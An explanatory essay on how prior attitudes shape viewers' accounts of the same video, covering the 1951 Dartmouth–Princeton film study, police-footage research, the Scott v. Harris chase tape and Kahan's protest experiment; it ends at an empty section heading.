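# How Prior Attitudes Shape What People See in the Same Video

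## What it means to see the same recording differently

People who watch the same video often give different accounts of what happened, and the differences tend to follow what they already thought of the people on screen. Research on this goes back to 1954, when two psychologists showed film of a college football game to supporters of both sides. Judges have faced the problem too. In Scott v. Harris, a 2007 case about a police car chase, the US Supreme Court was happy to let the tape "speak for itself". Scientific American's *Video evidence and eyewitness accounts* (2026) recounts that lower-court judges had watched the same footage and found for the driver. Later research covers arrests, protests and shootings, and the same question now arises for people who review recordings of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision.

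In an invented eight-second clip, filmed by a fixed camera above a stadium gate, a steward in a yellow vest walks towards a man in the queue. There is a low kerb just in front of the steward's left foot. He tips forward, both his hands land on the man's chest, and the man falls back against a barrier. Ruth, whom a steward once threw out of a concert for no reason she could see, reports that the steward shoved the man. Tomas, who worked as a steward for three summers, reports that the steward tripped and put out his hands to save himself. Both had a prior attitude, meaning a view of a person, group or system held before watching the footage.

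### Six points where viewers can part

Ruth and Tomas may have differed in where they looked, what they noticed, how they interpreted it, what they remembered, how they answered the question, or what verdict they gave.

Ruth may have watched the steward's hands while Tomas watched his feet. Nobody can follow everything in a moving scene, and Jones, Crozier and Strange (2018), in *Objectivity is a Myth for You but Not for Me or Police*, note that people tend to give whatever they attended to a larger causal role. They use the example of police interrogation videos. When the camera shows only the suspect, viewers discount the interrogator's part and rate the confession as more voluntary. When both people are in the frame, viewers judge much as readers of a transcript do. In those experiments the camera angle limited what everyone could see, whereas each viewer of the stadium gate recording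 selects what to watch.

Even a viewer looking at the kerb can miss the steward's toe touching it, which lasts perhaps a fifth of a second. Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice something in plain view while attention is elsewhere, and expectations influence what people miss. Tomas is ready for the trip because he has seen colleagues trip like this, but Ruth isn't expecting it.

Two viewers may also notice the same details of a person's posture and movement but interpret them differently. Duncan (1976), in *Differential Social Perception and Attribution of Intergroup Violence*, showed white undergraduates a videotape that they believed was a live interaction in another room. One person on the tape gives another an ambiguous shove, and the students labelled it more violent when the person shoving was Black. Sagar and Schofield (1980), in *Racial and behavioral cues in Black and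 White children's perceptions*, found a similar tendency among 80 sixth-grade boys, half of them Black and half white. Both groups rated ambiguously aggressive acts as meaner and more threatening when a Black figure performed them. In a same-footage study, all viewers see one recording and differ only in their attitudes or in what they hear about it. Neither experiment fits that definition, because the researchers changed the person performing the act. With Duncan's tapes, some of the difference could therefore come from how each actor pushed.

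Once the clip ends, viewers answer questions about it from memory, and what people learn after an event can alter what they remember of it. A memory effect can easily look like a visual one. In one line of experiments, people who threw a marble at a hole judged the hole bigger after a success than after a miss, but only when something hid the hole before they judged its size.

People can also remember a thing correctly and report something else. Schaffner and Luks (2017), in *This is what Trump voters said when asked to compare his inauguration*, showed 1,388 American adults photographs of the crowds at Donald Trump's and Barack Obama's inaugurations. Half were asked only which photo had more people in it. The Obama crowd was plainly larger, yet 15% of Trump voters chose the Trump photo, compared with 2% of Clinton voters and 3% of people who had not voted. Schaffner and Luks concluded that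 these respondents were voicing support for Trump. Ross and Levy (2023), in *Expressive responding in support of Donald Trump*, define expressive responding as claiming a belief one does not sincerely hold in order to support one's own group or show hostility to another. They repeated the inauguration study, which had by then appeared in a journal as *Misinformation or Expressive Responding?* (2018), and found the same effect, but smaller. However, Dolan (2025), in *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win*, reports evidence that partisan gaps in views of the US economy may be sincere.

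Two viewers can also sincerely give different answers because one needs less evidence than the other. Ruth may need less than Tomas before she will say "shove". Psychologists call this threshold the criterion and distinguish it from sensitivity, a viewer's ability to tell real shoves from stumbles.

Even if Ruth and Tomas agree that the steward tripped, they might reach different verdicts, because Ruth might still blame him for hurrying into a crowded queue. In FactCheck.org's *Politicians Reach Different Conclusions on Minnesota Shooting Video* (2026), John R. Black, a former law enforcement officer who testifies as an expert on police practices, says that people on screen act without knowing how things will turn out, while viewers know the ending and tend to judge the outcome instead of the decision. The same trip may look much more blameworthy if the man at the barrier breaks his wrist.

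### Why answers alone do not locate the difference

Most studies of this effect record only the answers viewers give after watching. If people with Ruth's attitude say "shove" more often than people with Tomas's, any of the six explanations could account for the difference. Which one is correct matters, because rewatching the clip may change the mind of a viewer who missed the kerb, but not of one who counts any careless contact as a shove.

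Writers on the subject nevertheless often describe such results as differences in seeing. Motivated perception is the claim that wishes or loyalties change what people see, not only what they conclude. Firestone's *Précis of “Cognition does not affect perception”* (2019) disputes a broad family of such claims. More than 175 papers since 1995 had reported that states such as desire or guilt alter vision, for example that an object looks closer to someone who wants it or that a hill looks steeper to someone wearing a heavy backpack. Firestone argues that none of these papers demonstrates a change in vision itself, because each confuses seeing with something else, such as judging, remembering or guessing what the experimenter hopes to hear.

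The argument rests on experiments whose logic can be seen in an old debate about El Greco. Astigmatism can't explain the elongated figures in his paintings, though critics once thought it did, because a painter who saw the world stretched would also see his canvas stretched, and the two distortions would cancel out. Firestone applied the same reasoning to a report that people who think about their own unethical acts see the room as darker. Subjects in the original study rated the room's brightness with a number, while Firestone had subjects pick a matching grey patch. If guilt darkened everything they saw, the patches would look darker too and the effect would vanish. Subjects still picked darker patches, so the effect must have come from something other than how the room looked.

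In another case, people who held a wide rod across their bodies judged a gap to be narrower. The effect disappeared when Firestone falsely told subjects that the rod was there to help them balance, so Firestone traced it to their guesses about the rod's purpose.

It is uncertain how far this applies to video, because a viewer has to piece together an event like a shove from movement, whereas brightness and width are simple properties. Firestone also leaves shifts of gaze and attention out of the disputed claim, since nobody doubts that people see more of what they look at. That exclusion matters little for a juror, because someone whose dislike of stewards keeps her eyes on their hands will miss the kerb even if her visual system works like everyone else's. So loyalty could change what a viewer sees of a recording even if Firestone is right about vision.

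Asking viewers where their accounts diverged probably won't settle the question. Jones and colleagues had people imagine a crime as witnessed by themselves, by an average American and by an average police officer, sometimes live and sometimes on video. Participants denied that bias would affect their own inferences and memories, but did not deny that it would affect the average American's. Nobody in the study watched any footage, but *In the Eyes of the Law* (Granot, Balcetis and colleagues, 2018), a review of research on video evidence, also concludes that people are largely unaware of their biases when they process such evidence.

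### Measuring attitudes and assigning information

In these studies, researchers either measure viewers' attitudes and show everyone the same clip, or randomly assign what each viewer hears about the clip.

In *Will Putting Cameras on Police Reduce Polarization?*, Sommers (2016) asked 1,361 people in fifteen American cities to rate their agreement with seven statements, such as "You generally like the police officers who work in your neighborhood", and averaged the ratings into a single score for identification with the police. Everyone watched the same three clips of real encounters, filmed from police cars. On all three, people who identified more strongly with the police gave accounts more favourable to the officers. The pattern held whether participants rated their attitudes before or after watching, which makes it unlikely that the clips had produced the attitudes.

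But Sommers could not assign attitudes to participants. People who identify with the police probably differ from those who do not in age, race and how often officers have stopped them, and any of these differences could produce the gap. Tomas, for example, trusts stewards but has also watched many of them trip. If he reads the clip correctly, that may be entirely because of his experience rather than his trust.

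Statistical adjustment helps only in part, because it covers only the traits that researchers thought to measure. Sommers found that race mostly did not predict judgments once the analysis included identification. But in three of six comparisons involving a Black citizen and white officers, Black viewers made judgments less favourable to the police than other viewers with similar levels of identification did.

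Random assignment also controls for unmeasured traits. Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2012), in *They Saw a Protest*, showed all their subjects the same video of a demonstration. Half believed the demonstrators were protesting against abortion outside a clinic, and half believed they were protesting against the US military's "don't ask, don't tell" policy outside a campus recruitment office. The subjects played jurors in a suit the protesters had brought against the police, as the Cultural Cognition Project's *I see "They Saw a Protest"* explains. Because chance decided who heard which story, the two groups should match on average in age, race, past experience and every other trait. If their accounts differ by more than chance would produce, the story caused the difference.

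When viewers given different labels report seeing different things, it does not follow that loyalty caused the difference. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) argue in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* that changing a label usually changes other things along with people's motives. They were writing about experiments on political reasoning, but the point also applies to footage. If half the viewers of the stadium clip are told that the steward lost his last job for hitting a customer, they may dislike him, but they also have a fairly good reason to think a shove more likely, which an impartial viewer would take into account.

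Many studies combine the two designs, so each part of their results needs to be interpreted separately. Kahan and colleagues also compared subjects by cultural worldview, a person's preferences about social order, and found that people with opposing worldviews disagreed sharply even when they had heard the same story. The researchers randomly assigned the story but not the worldviews. *At the nexus of observational and experimental research* (2017), published in the political science journal *Political Behavior*, warns more generally that measured traits bring the usual confounds of survey data into an experiment, where researchers too easily ignore them.

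### Questions of fact and evaluations

People who watch the same video can disagree about facts, such as whether a car crossed the line, but they can also agree on every fact and disagree about an evaluation, such as whether force was justified. Seth Stoughton, a law professor who studies policing, draws this distinction in *Politicians Reach Different Conclusions on Minnesota Shooting Video*, which concerns the killing of Renee Good by an Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agent in Minneapolis in January 2026. Viewers may disagree about whether the agent stood in front of the car or beside it. They may also agree that he stood beside it and disagree about whether he was in danger or whether he should have fired.

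Sommers had participants rate factual statements (the officer displayed or used a weapon, the citizen complied) separately from statements about fairness (the officer treated the citizen with respect) and global statements about the officer's conduct, such as whether he deserved punishment. The table shows how much pro-police judgment rose, on a seven-point scale, for each additional point of identification with the police.

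| Clip | Factual | Fairness | Global |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizen who resists | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Citizen who is aggressive | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Citizen who is confused but compliant | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.19 |

Attitudes were correlated with factual answers on every clip, but less strongly than with judgments of fairness or overall conduct. The predicted gap between the two ends of the identification scale is a little over 0.8 of a point on factual statements about the resisting citizen and about 1.7 points on global judgments. If Sommers had averaged all three kinds of statement into one score, the figure for that clip would have been 0.22, and readers could not have told whether people disagreed about what the officer did or only about whether he should have done it. Studies that mix factual and value statements have this problem, because a large gap in a mixed score may come almost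 entirely from values.

Even Sommers's factual scale is partly subjective. An independent rater placed each of its statements on the objective side of a seven-point scale, but one was about whether the officer used insulting language, and people can disagree about what counts as an insult. Sommers concedes that the line between objective and subjective judgments can be blurry.

Footage does not always answer a factual question. YouGov's *How watching video of the Minneapolis ICE shooting affects Americans' polarized views* (2026) reports a poll taken about ten days after Good's death, in which 67% of Republicans and 13% of Democrats said that her car had made contact with an agent. That 54-point difference is far larger than any gap over the inauguration photographs, so insincere answers of the kind Schaffner and Luks found would have to be much more common here to explain it. But the early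 bystander video left it unclear whether the car struck the agent, so the best answer from that footage alone was "not sure". The respondents also had not all watched the same recording, and many had presumably heard the event described before they were polled.

Questions about intent are even harder to classify. In the same poll, 53% of Republicans and 3% of Democrats said that Good was trying to run over an agent. There is a fact about what she intended, but no video can show what goes on in a person's mind, as Black says of the agent who fired. The word "shove" raises the same difficulty at the stadium gate, because a shove is an intentional push. Ruth and Tomas could agree on what every frame shows and still disagree about whether the push was a shove. A researcher who wants to know what they saw would do better to ask whether the steward's foot touched the kerb.

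## Viewers with different loyalties: the football film and the Scott v. Harris chase

The rules of American football define a foul, but somebody has to judge whether a particular tackle broke them. In *They Saw a Game* (1954), Hastorf and Cantril asked two sets of supporters to count the fouls in the same film of a match between Dartmouth College and Princeton University, played on 23 November 1951. Princeton had won all its earlier games that season, and its star, Dick Kazmaier, had just appeared on the cover of *Time* magazine. He left the field in the second quarter with a broken nose, and a Dartmouth player went off in the third with a broken leg. The referees penalised Dartmouth 70 yards and Princeton 25.

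Princeton's student daily then wrote that Dartmouth was mainly to blame. Dartmouth's paper called this an unjustifiable accusation and wrote that Princeton's coach had goaded his players into retaliating. A week after the match, Hastorf of Dartmouth and Cantril of Princeton gave questionnaires to 163 Dartmouth and 161 Princeton undergraduates. Among the Princeton students, 86% thought that Dartmouth had started the rough play. Only 36% of the Dartmouth students thought so, and 53% blamed both teams. But 67% of the Dartmouth students and 29% of the Princeton students had not been at the game, so many of them were relying at least partly on what they had read or heard.

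Hastorf and Cantril then showed the same film of the game to 48 Dartmouth students and 49 Princeton students. As they watched, the students noted each infraction they saw and rated it "mild" or "flagrant". The two groups counted nearly the same number of infractions by the Princeton team, an average of 4.4 among Dartmouth students and 4.2 among Princeton students. But Princeton students counted an average of 9.8 infractions by the Dartmouth team, while Dartmouth students counted 4.3. Princeton students also rated about two of Dartmouth's infractions flagrant for every one they rated mild, while Dartmouth students rated about equal numbers of their own team's infractions flagrant and mild.

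Because the students answered while the film was running, forgetting can't explain much of the gap. It is harder to tell which group was closer to the truth. The two groups' counts differed only for Dartmouth's fouls. If each group had simply been keen to catch the other team's fouls, Dartmouth students should have counted more fouls by Princeton than Princeton students did, but they didn't. The referees' penalties look more like the Princeton students' tally, at nearly three yards against Dartmouth for each yard against Princeton, although yardage is only a rough guide to the number of fouls. Dartmouth students may have overlooked fouls by their own players, Princeton students may have counted ordinary tackles as fouls, or both. Nobody prepared an independent list of the infractions in the film, so it is impossible to work out either group's sensitivity or criterion.

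The groups differed in more than loyalty. The Dartmouth students watched on 7 December and the Princeton students in early January, which gave the Princeton students several more weeks to hear about the match. The Princeton students also disagreed a good deal among themselves, with a standard deviation of 5.7 around their average of 9.8.

Hastorf and Cantril concluded that "there is no such 'thing' as a 'game' existing 'out there'" for people merely to observe. They argued that viewers experience only the happenings that connect with the purposes and assumptions they bring. Their data fit that idea, but would also fit Princeton students seeing the same things as Dartmouth students and ticking more boxes out of team spirit. Boon and Davies (1996), in *Extra-stimulus influences on eyewitness perception and recall*, note that people have widely cited the study as evidence of unwitting distortion.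 The ticked boxes cannot show whether the students were unaware of any distortion.

Later writers have also misdescribed what the students did. A passage from *They Saw a Protest* that the Cultural Cognition Project has republished describes them as judging whether the referees' calls were correct and finding more errors in the calls against their own school. In the original study, the students counted infractions, and nobody asked them about the referees.

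A Dartmouth alumnus in the Midwest, who had heard about his team's many infractions, previewed a copy of the film and could not find them. He sent the college a telegram saying that an important part seemed to have been cut. He asked for the missing piece by air mail and added that his group had splicing equipment.

In *The Hostile Media Phenomenon*, Vallone, Ross and Lepper (1985) showed Stanford students the same television news reports on the 1982 massacre of civilians in Beirut refugee camps. Pro-Israeli and pro-Arab students each rated the reports as biased against their own side. Both groups also recalled more negative than positive references to their side and expected the reports to turn neutral viewers against it. Unlike in the football study, at least one group must have been wrong about the overall slant, because the coverage couldn't be slanted against both sides.

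Vallone and colleagues proposed two mechanisms. Partisans may report different content, as the football supporters did. They may also agree on the content but find a balanced report unfair because they are convinced their side is right. In both groups, the students who knew more about the crisis perceived more bias.

### The chase and the two readings of the tape

Judges, unlike supporters and partisans, are supposed to put their allegiances aside. Scott v. Harris began just before 11 p.m. on 29 March 2001, when a county deputy in Georgia clocked 19-year-old Victor Harris driving at 73 miles per hour in a 55-mile-per-hour zone. Harris sped away, and Deputy Timothy Scott, who heard the radio call, joined the chase without knowing why it had begun. Harris turned into the car park of a closed shopping centre, where police cars nearly boxed him in, collided with Scott's car and got back onto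 the road. The chase reached speeds above 85 miles per hour, mostly on two-lane roads. After six minutes and nearly ten miles, Scott got permission to spin Harris's car to a stop, but decided they were going too fast for that and rammed the car from behind. It ran down an embankment and overturned, leaving Harris paralysed from the neck down.

Harris sued Scott, claiming that he had used excessive force in breach of the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable seizures. Scott asked for summary judgment, which ends a civil case without a trial. A judge may grant it only if no reasonable jury could find for the other side, and must read any genuinely disputed facts in that side's favour. The trial judge refused, and the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Georgia, upheld the refusal. The appeals court described mostly empty roads and a driver who stayed in control, slowed for turns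 and intersections, and usually signalled.

In *Scott v. Harris* (2007), eight U.S. Supreme Court justices rejected this account. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for them that a reader of the lower court's opinion would think Harris had been "attempting to pass his driving test". On the tape, Scalia saw a car race down narrow roads, swerve around more than a dozen others, cross the double yellow line, force traffic in both directions onto the shoulder and run several red lights. He concluded that no reasonable jury could believe Harris's version.

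Justice John Paul Stevens watched the same tape and wrote that it confirmed the lower courts' description. He argued that the drivers on the shoulder had pulled over because they heard the sirens, as they would for an ambulance. By his count, Harris moved into the opposite lane no more than five times, always to pass, usually with his turn signal on, and never with a car coming towards him. Once Harris slowed and waited for oncoming traffic before overtaking. He went through only two intersections with traffic lights. All the other cars in sight there were standing still, and the camera was too far back to show clearly whether the lights were red when he reached them. Stevens saw nothing on the tape that he considered a close call.

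Much of this disagreement is about how to interpret the footage. Both men saw cars at the side of the road, but they disagreed about why the cars were there and how dangerous it is to overtake on a two-lane road at night. Stevens suggested that his colleagues might have reacted more calmly had they learned to drive when such roads were normal. He also thought that flashes they may have taken for lightning or explosions were only headlights. A few points were matters of fact, such as whether a car was approaching when Harris crossed the line, and at least one of the men was wrong about those.

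The appeals court's more favourable account of Harris's driving is weaker evidence that judges saw the tape differently, because the law required that court to take the facts from Harris's side, and its opinion said it was doing so. The court also decided only that a jury should hear the case. The Supreme Court did not divide along its usual ideological lines. Two of its liberals, Justices Ruth Bader Ginsburg and Stephen Breyer, joined Scalia. Breyer told Harris's lawyer at oral argument that he had agreed with the lower court's opinion until he watched the tape. He listed the weaving, the oncoming cars and the red light, and the lawyer answered, "Well, I didn't see that."

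Scalia answered Stevens's reading in a footnote, offering to let the videotape speak for itself and giving a web address where the public could watch it. The video ran just under sixteen minutes, according to SCOTUSblog. Wasserman (2008), in *Video Evidence and Summary Judgment*, argued that the Court had fallen for the myth that video is an objective, unambiguous record that needs no interpretation.

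### Showing the tape to 1,350 people

In *Whose Eyes Are You Going to Believe?*, Kahan, Hoffman and Braman (2009) took up the invitation to watch the tape. They thought one more viewer agreeing with Scalia would settle nothing, because it would show only what that person saw. They wanted many viewers with different backgrounds, and they wanted to know what those who disagreed with Scalia had in common.

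In September and October 2007, about 1,350 adults took part, drawn at random from an online panel of some 40,000 Americans. Each read a short introduction that asked them to act as jurors and listed facts both parties accepted, including that Harris was speeding and refused to stop, that nobody had reported the car stolen, that Scott knew ramming could kill, and that Harris was paralysed. They then watched a colour video lasting about six minutes. Two police cars had filmed the chase and swapped places halfway through, so the researchers joined the footage from whichever car was in front, because only that footage shows Harris. The file on the Court's website was in black and white, and many headlights and street signs appeared in it as unexplained flashes. The participants' video was therefore closer to what the justices had watched than the version the Court offered to the public.

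Afterwards the participants answered five questions. Four asked how far they agreed, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 6 ("strongly agree"), that:

- Harris's driving put the public at great risk of death;
- it put the police at serious risk of death;
- the chase was not worth the danger to the public, and the police should have tried to arrest him later;
- the danger he posed justified ending the chase in a way that put his life at risk.

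For the fifth item, participants rated who was more at fault for the risk to the public, on a scale from 1 (the police, by a lot) to 5 (Harris, by a lot).

The participants had completed a survey of their cultural worldviews several weeks before watching the tape, so the tape can't have produced those worldviews. The scheme comes from the anthropologist Mary Douglas and has two scales. On the first, hierarchical people prefer a society that assigns rights, duties and opportunities by fairly fixed traits such as gender, class and family line, while egalitarian people reject such distinctions. On the second, individualists expect people to secure their own welfare without help or interference, while communitarians hold society responsible for it. Participants rated their agreement with statements such as "it's society's responsibility to make sure everyone's basic needs are met".

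Kahan and colleagues expected worldviews to matter largely because of identity-protective cognition, the tendency to process information in ways that protect the beliefs common in one's own group. Someone whose friends and family all believe that the police abuse their power might fall out with them, or have to think less of their judgment, if she concluded otherwise. Kahan and colleagues also drew on research showing that when people disapprove of someone's conduct, they see that person's acts as more harmful and more deliberate. They therefore predicted that hierarchical individualists would resent Harris for defying the police, and that egalitarian communitarians would be angrier at the officers.

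Most participants sided with the Court. About 75% agreed that the force was justified, and 74% thought Harris was more at fault than the police (60% chose "much more" and 14% "slightly more"). Opinion was more evenly divided on whether the police should have chased him at all, with 45% saying the chase was not worth the risk. Average responses still differed noticeably between groups.

| Group | Deadly risk to public (1–6) | Chase not worth it (1–6) | Force justified (1–6) |
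|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 4.42 | 3.87 | 3.51 |
| White | 5.03 | 3.04 | 4.55 |
| Democrats | 4.85 | 3.55 | 4.07 |
| Republicans | 5.14 | 2.70 | 4.82 |
| Egalitarians | 4.90 | 3.52 | 4.14 |
| Hierarchs | 5.05 | 2.84 | 4.73 |
| Communitarians | 4.94 | 3.38 | 4.23 |
| Individualists | 5.02 | 2.96 | 4.65 |

Participants earning $50,000 a year or more were more favorable to the police than those earning under $35,000, but college graduates were less favorable than people who had not gone beyond high school. Living in a city made no difference. Kahan and colleagues also checked Stevens's guess that older drivers would see Harris's driving more calmly, and found no sign of it. Participants over 53 were more likely than those under 37 to think the chase was not worth the risk, but the two groups rated Harris's driving as almost equally dangerous.

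Averages for single traits understate how much people who differ on several traits disagree. Kahan and colleagues therefore used a statistical model of all the answers to predict how four imaginary jurors would respond. Ron is a wealthy, very conservative white man from Arizona with strongly hierarchical and individualist views. Linda is a Black woman from Pennsylvania with a modest income, a liberal Democrat with strongly egalitarian and communitarian views. Bernie, a white professor from Vermont, shares her politics and is even more egalitarian. Pat is average in every respect. The table shows the predicted share of people like each of them who would agree at least slightly.

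| Profile | Harris posed a deadly risk to the public | Harris more at fault than the police | Force justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ron | 93% | 94% | 87% |
| Pat | 88% | 79% | 78% |
| Bernie | 75% | 47% | 42% |
| Linda | 67% | 29% | 36% |

On the last question, the predictions are that 87% of people like Ron would agree and 65% of people like Linda would disagree. The figures for people like Linda add up to 101% because of rounding.

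### How much of the gap comes from watching the tape

Ron and Linda are chosen to be far apart, and few Americans resemble either of them on every trait. Background predicted ordinary participants' answers poorly. A model that included race, sex, age, income, education, region, family, party, ideology and both worldview scales accounted for 11 percent of the variation in answers about whether the force was justified (R² = 0.11). Across the questions, R² ranged from 0.04 for the risk to the police to 0.14 for relative fault. The remaining variation came from something else, such as other experiences and attitudes or the randomness in how people use a six-point scale, so two participants with the same profile could easily disagree.

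Differences between groups can still be real when R² is this low, and they matter in a courtroom, where twelve people or fewer decide. The Black and white averages on the force question are 1.04 points apart. That is a little over 0.6 standard deviations, based on the spread of answers in the whole sample, and about half the size of the gap over Dartmouth's infractions. But the panel was only 6% Black, so the Black average comes from roughly 80 people. At 3.51, that average is almost exactly the midpoint of the scale, and none of the groups that Kahan and colleagues compared opposed the use of force on average.

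Race was also the strongest predictor across the five questions, even in a model that controlled for worldviews and politics. This is hard to explain by worldviews alone, although Kahan and colleagues had predicted a difference by race because Black Americans are more likely to have had bad experiences with the police and to have friends and relatives who have. If so, some Black viewers may have been protecting a belief that their group holds, while others may have drawn on greater knowledge of how police chases go wrong. Kahan and colleagues couldn't separate these explanations because they measured neither experience of the police nor trust in them. In a later study, Sommers asked about identification with the police, but not about the reasons for it.

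A more basic problem with the design is that every participant watched the video. Without a comparison group who read only the introduction, nobody can tell how much of the disagreement came from the footage. Someone who already believed that police should never chase speeding drivers could have answered the third question before watching. Such a person would have learned from the introduction that the original offence was speeding, that nobody had reported the car stolen and that the crash had paralysed Harris. The video could have increased the disagreement that this information alone would have produced, reduced it or left it unchanged.

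The size of the disagreement also depended on the question. The groups differed least on whether Harris's driving put the public at great risk of death, which is the most factual of the questions. Egalitarians and hierarchs were 0.15 of a point apart on that question, 0.59 on whether the force was justified and 0.68 on whether the chase was worth it. After other traits were controlled for, the hierarchy scale was a statistically significant predictor of every answer except the one about risk to the public. Ron's and Linda's predicted answers are 26 points apart on that risk and 65 points apart on fault.

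Deciding who was more at fault and whether force was justified requires evaluation. The question about force also combines two judgments. A viewer who thought Harris was harmless would disagree that force was justified, but so would one who thought he was a menace but believed that nobody should be paralysed for speeding away from the police. Kahan and colleagues described the pattern as "constrained dissensus" rather than an even split. They meant that the public broadly agreed with the Court on everything except the decision to give chase, and that members of the dissenting minority had a good deal in common.

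### Whether the questions matched the Court's own

Orin Kerr, a law professor who had worked on the case for Scott, thought the study had tested the wrong thing. He explained why in *“Whose Eyes Are You Going to Believe,” And Whose Version of the Fourth Amendment?*, a Volokh Conspiracy blog post about an early draft. As he read the ruling, a jury's view mattered only to whether this was a dangerous high-speed chase that threatened bystanders' lives. If it was, the Court's rule made the ramming constitutional. Only the first two survey questions come near that point, and large majorities agreed with Scalia on both. The striking divisions between Ron and Linda appeared on whether the chase was worth it and who was at fault, which Kerr regarded as the researchers' own idea of what the Fourth Amendment should ask. If anything, he wrote, the results suggested that Scalia had been right about reasonable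 jurors.

The opinion gives Kerr's reading considerable support. Scalia wrote in a footnote that once the Court had settled the facts, the reasonableness of the ramming was "a pure question of law". A post on the Marquette University Law School Faculty Blog, *What Do Reasonable Jurors Get to Decide After Scott v. Harris?* (2008), reads the opinion the same way but is much more critical of it. The majority applied the phrase "no reasonable jury" only to whether Harris's driving was dangerous, and decided fault and justification itself. On this view, the ruling insulted juries in general rather than jurors with particular politics.

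Kahan and colleagues replied that Scalia had defended his rule by claiming there was only one reasonable way to weigh the risks in such a chase. They wanted to find out whether ordinary people would weigh them the same way, and they could not have learned whether the Court's question was a good one by asking only that question. They add in the published article that the opinion was unclear. Ginsburg joined it but did not read it as laying down a fixed rule. Breyer also joined, but he called the rule "too absolute" and thought the tape showed how much such cases depend on their facts.

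In The Volokh Conspiracy's *More on Scott v. Harris*, Kerr replied that the argument was now about who should make Fourth Amendment law. He wrote that judges set those rules and juries almost never play a part. Doctrines such as qualified immunity, which protects officials from being sued unless they broke clearly established law, keep most close cases away from juries anyway. He thought the paper mixed a useful warning about judges' self-awareness with a proposal to change constitutional law, and that the proposal needed its own defence.

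Kerr's objection refutes any reading of the study that has Americans deeply split over whether Harris drove dangerously. It is weaker against the claim that some identifiable viewers did not see what the Court said everyone must see, since a third of people like Linda would not agree that Harris put the public at great risk of death. However, the survey's wording is stronger than the Court's rule. If a viewer thought the chase endangered lives but did not think the risk of death was "great", she would count as a dissenter in the survey even though she agreed with Scalia on the point that decided the case.

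### Whether the dissenting viewers were unreasonable

Kahan and colleagues accepted that most Americans would side with the Court, but asked whether that was enough to deny Harris a trial. They observed that almost any case would produce a few jurors who saw the facts oddly. A judge can ignore such people without harming the law's legitimacy, because they have only an unusual opinion in common. But the people who disagreed with the Court in *Scott* shared experiences and commitments that shaped their view of the chase. By declaring that no reasonable person could hold that view, they argued, the Court told recognisable groups of citizens that their understanding of the police did not deserve a hearing.

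One might object that a group can share a mistake. If people like Linda blame the police because of identity-protective cognition, which leads people to keep their beliefs whatever the evidence, that seems an odd reason to call their view reasonable. Kahan and colleagues could answer that the same process affects Ron. Viewers who admire authority were at least as firm in their opinions, and there is no neutral viewer to measure the others against, so the bias cannot count against only one side. This removes one reason for dismissing Linda while trusting Ron, but it does not show that she is right about the chase.

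Most of their argument does not depend on who is right, because they deny that accuracy is the main purpose of a jury. If it were, they write, the law would use trained professionals to find facts. Juries draw on the experience of ordinary people and oblige the winning side to listen first to the losing side. A group whose view a jury has heard and rejected has some reason to accept the verdict as its own law. The researchers think deliberation in *Scott* would probably have left most jurors' opinions unchanged, but that it still should have happened. They do not present their survey as a forecast of the verdict, since real jurors would have heard witnesses and lawyers and argued with one another. Readers who believe that trials exist mainly to establish what happened will find this part of the argument much weaker.

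They were also careful not to say that Scott should have lost. The Court could have reached the same result by arguing that the law on police chases needs to be uniform, or that damages awards would encourage drivers to flee. It could also have held that voters, who share the roads with the police, can control reckless pursuits through their elected officials. Kahan had made this last argument to the Court on behalf of a group of local governments supporting Scott, so he and Kerr had both worked on Scott's side. A ruling on any of these grounds would have disappointed people like Linda and Bernie without implying that they were unreasonable.

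Kahan and colleagues call the Court's error cognitive illiberalism. Most people in a liberal society do not want the law to impose one group's way of life on everyone else, and they expect it to pursue shared goals such as safety. But if people unconsciously fit their beliefs about what is dangerous to their own values, a judge can favour one way of life while sincerely believing that she has only described the facts. The researchers connect this with naïve realism, the tendency to notice how values shape other people's beliefs but not one's own. The justices in Scalia's majority could easily have assumed that politics shaped the views of anyone persuaded by Harris's case, without asking whether it shaped their own.

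They propose that before ruling that no reasonable juror could disagree, a judge should try to picture the people who would. If she can imagine only a few scattered eccentrics, she should go ahead. If she can picture a recognisable group, she should send the case to a jury or find a reason for her ruling that does not call the group's view of the facts unreasonable. They expect this check to prevent few rulings, since most lawsuits do not divide people by culture. They also say that judges' own backgrounds might sway them even while they carry it out.

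## Experiments that change what viewers are told about the footage

Everyone in the *Scott v. Harris* survey read the same introduction, so the researchers could compare different kinds of viewers but could not test whether a different story would have changed how a viewer judged the driving. Randomly assigning the story lets researchers test this. They use the same method when they label a single piece of work "human" or "AI". For *They Saw a Protest*, Kahan and colleagues needed a film that could pass for two different demonstrations.

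### Making one film fit two protests

The researchers found no suitable stock footage, because people who protest against abortion tend to look very different from people who protest against military recruiters. Then, in the winter of 2009, members of the Westboro Baptist Church, a small Kansas church notorious for picketing against gay people, came to Cambridge, Massachusetts, and drew a large crowd of counter-demonstrators. According to the Cultural Cognition Project, the researchers cut usable scenes from 90 minutes of footage. They tested the edited video on judges and lawyers, who believed whichever story they were told about it.

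The stories about the abortion clinic and the campus recruitment centre were both false. The supposed target of the second protest was "don't ask, don't tell", the rule that kept openly gay and lesbian people out of the US military. According to the Volokh Conspiracy, the study used two videos that were identical except for edits that changed what the crowd appeared to be protesting about, so it fits the definition of a same-footage study with that small exception.

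According to the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight*, the subjects were about 200 American adults from a diverse panel. They judged a lawsuit in which the police said they had broken up a demonstration because the protesters had threatened bystanders and kept them from entering a building. The protesters said they had only chanted and argued. Both sides agreed that the video was the key evidence. The law prohibited intentionally obstructing, intimidating or threatening anyone trying to enter, leave or lawfully stay on the premises. Subjects reported whether they saw the protesters do things like block pedestrians or scream in their faces, and then decided who should win.

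Kahan and colleagues chose this task because American courts have to separate harm caused by a protest's message from harm caused by the protesters' conduct. The First Amendment protects a protest however offensive its message, but the police may stop protesters who threaten people or block their way. The researchers suspected that jurors who disliked the message would more readily see threats and obstruction. If so, a rule meant to be neutral between ideas would punish people for expressing unpopular ones.

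The Supreme Court soon overturned a $5 million award to the family of a soldier whose funeral Westboro Baptist Church had picketed, ruling that the law cannot compensate people for distress that a message causes. A state might respond by prohibiting picketers from "intimidating" mourners. Kahan expects that jurors would then unconsciously rely on their dislike of the message when deciding whether the picketers had been intimidating.

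### What the four groups reported

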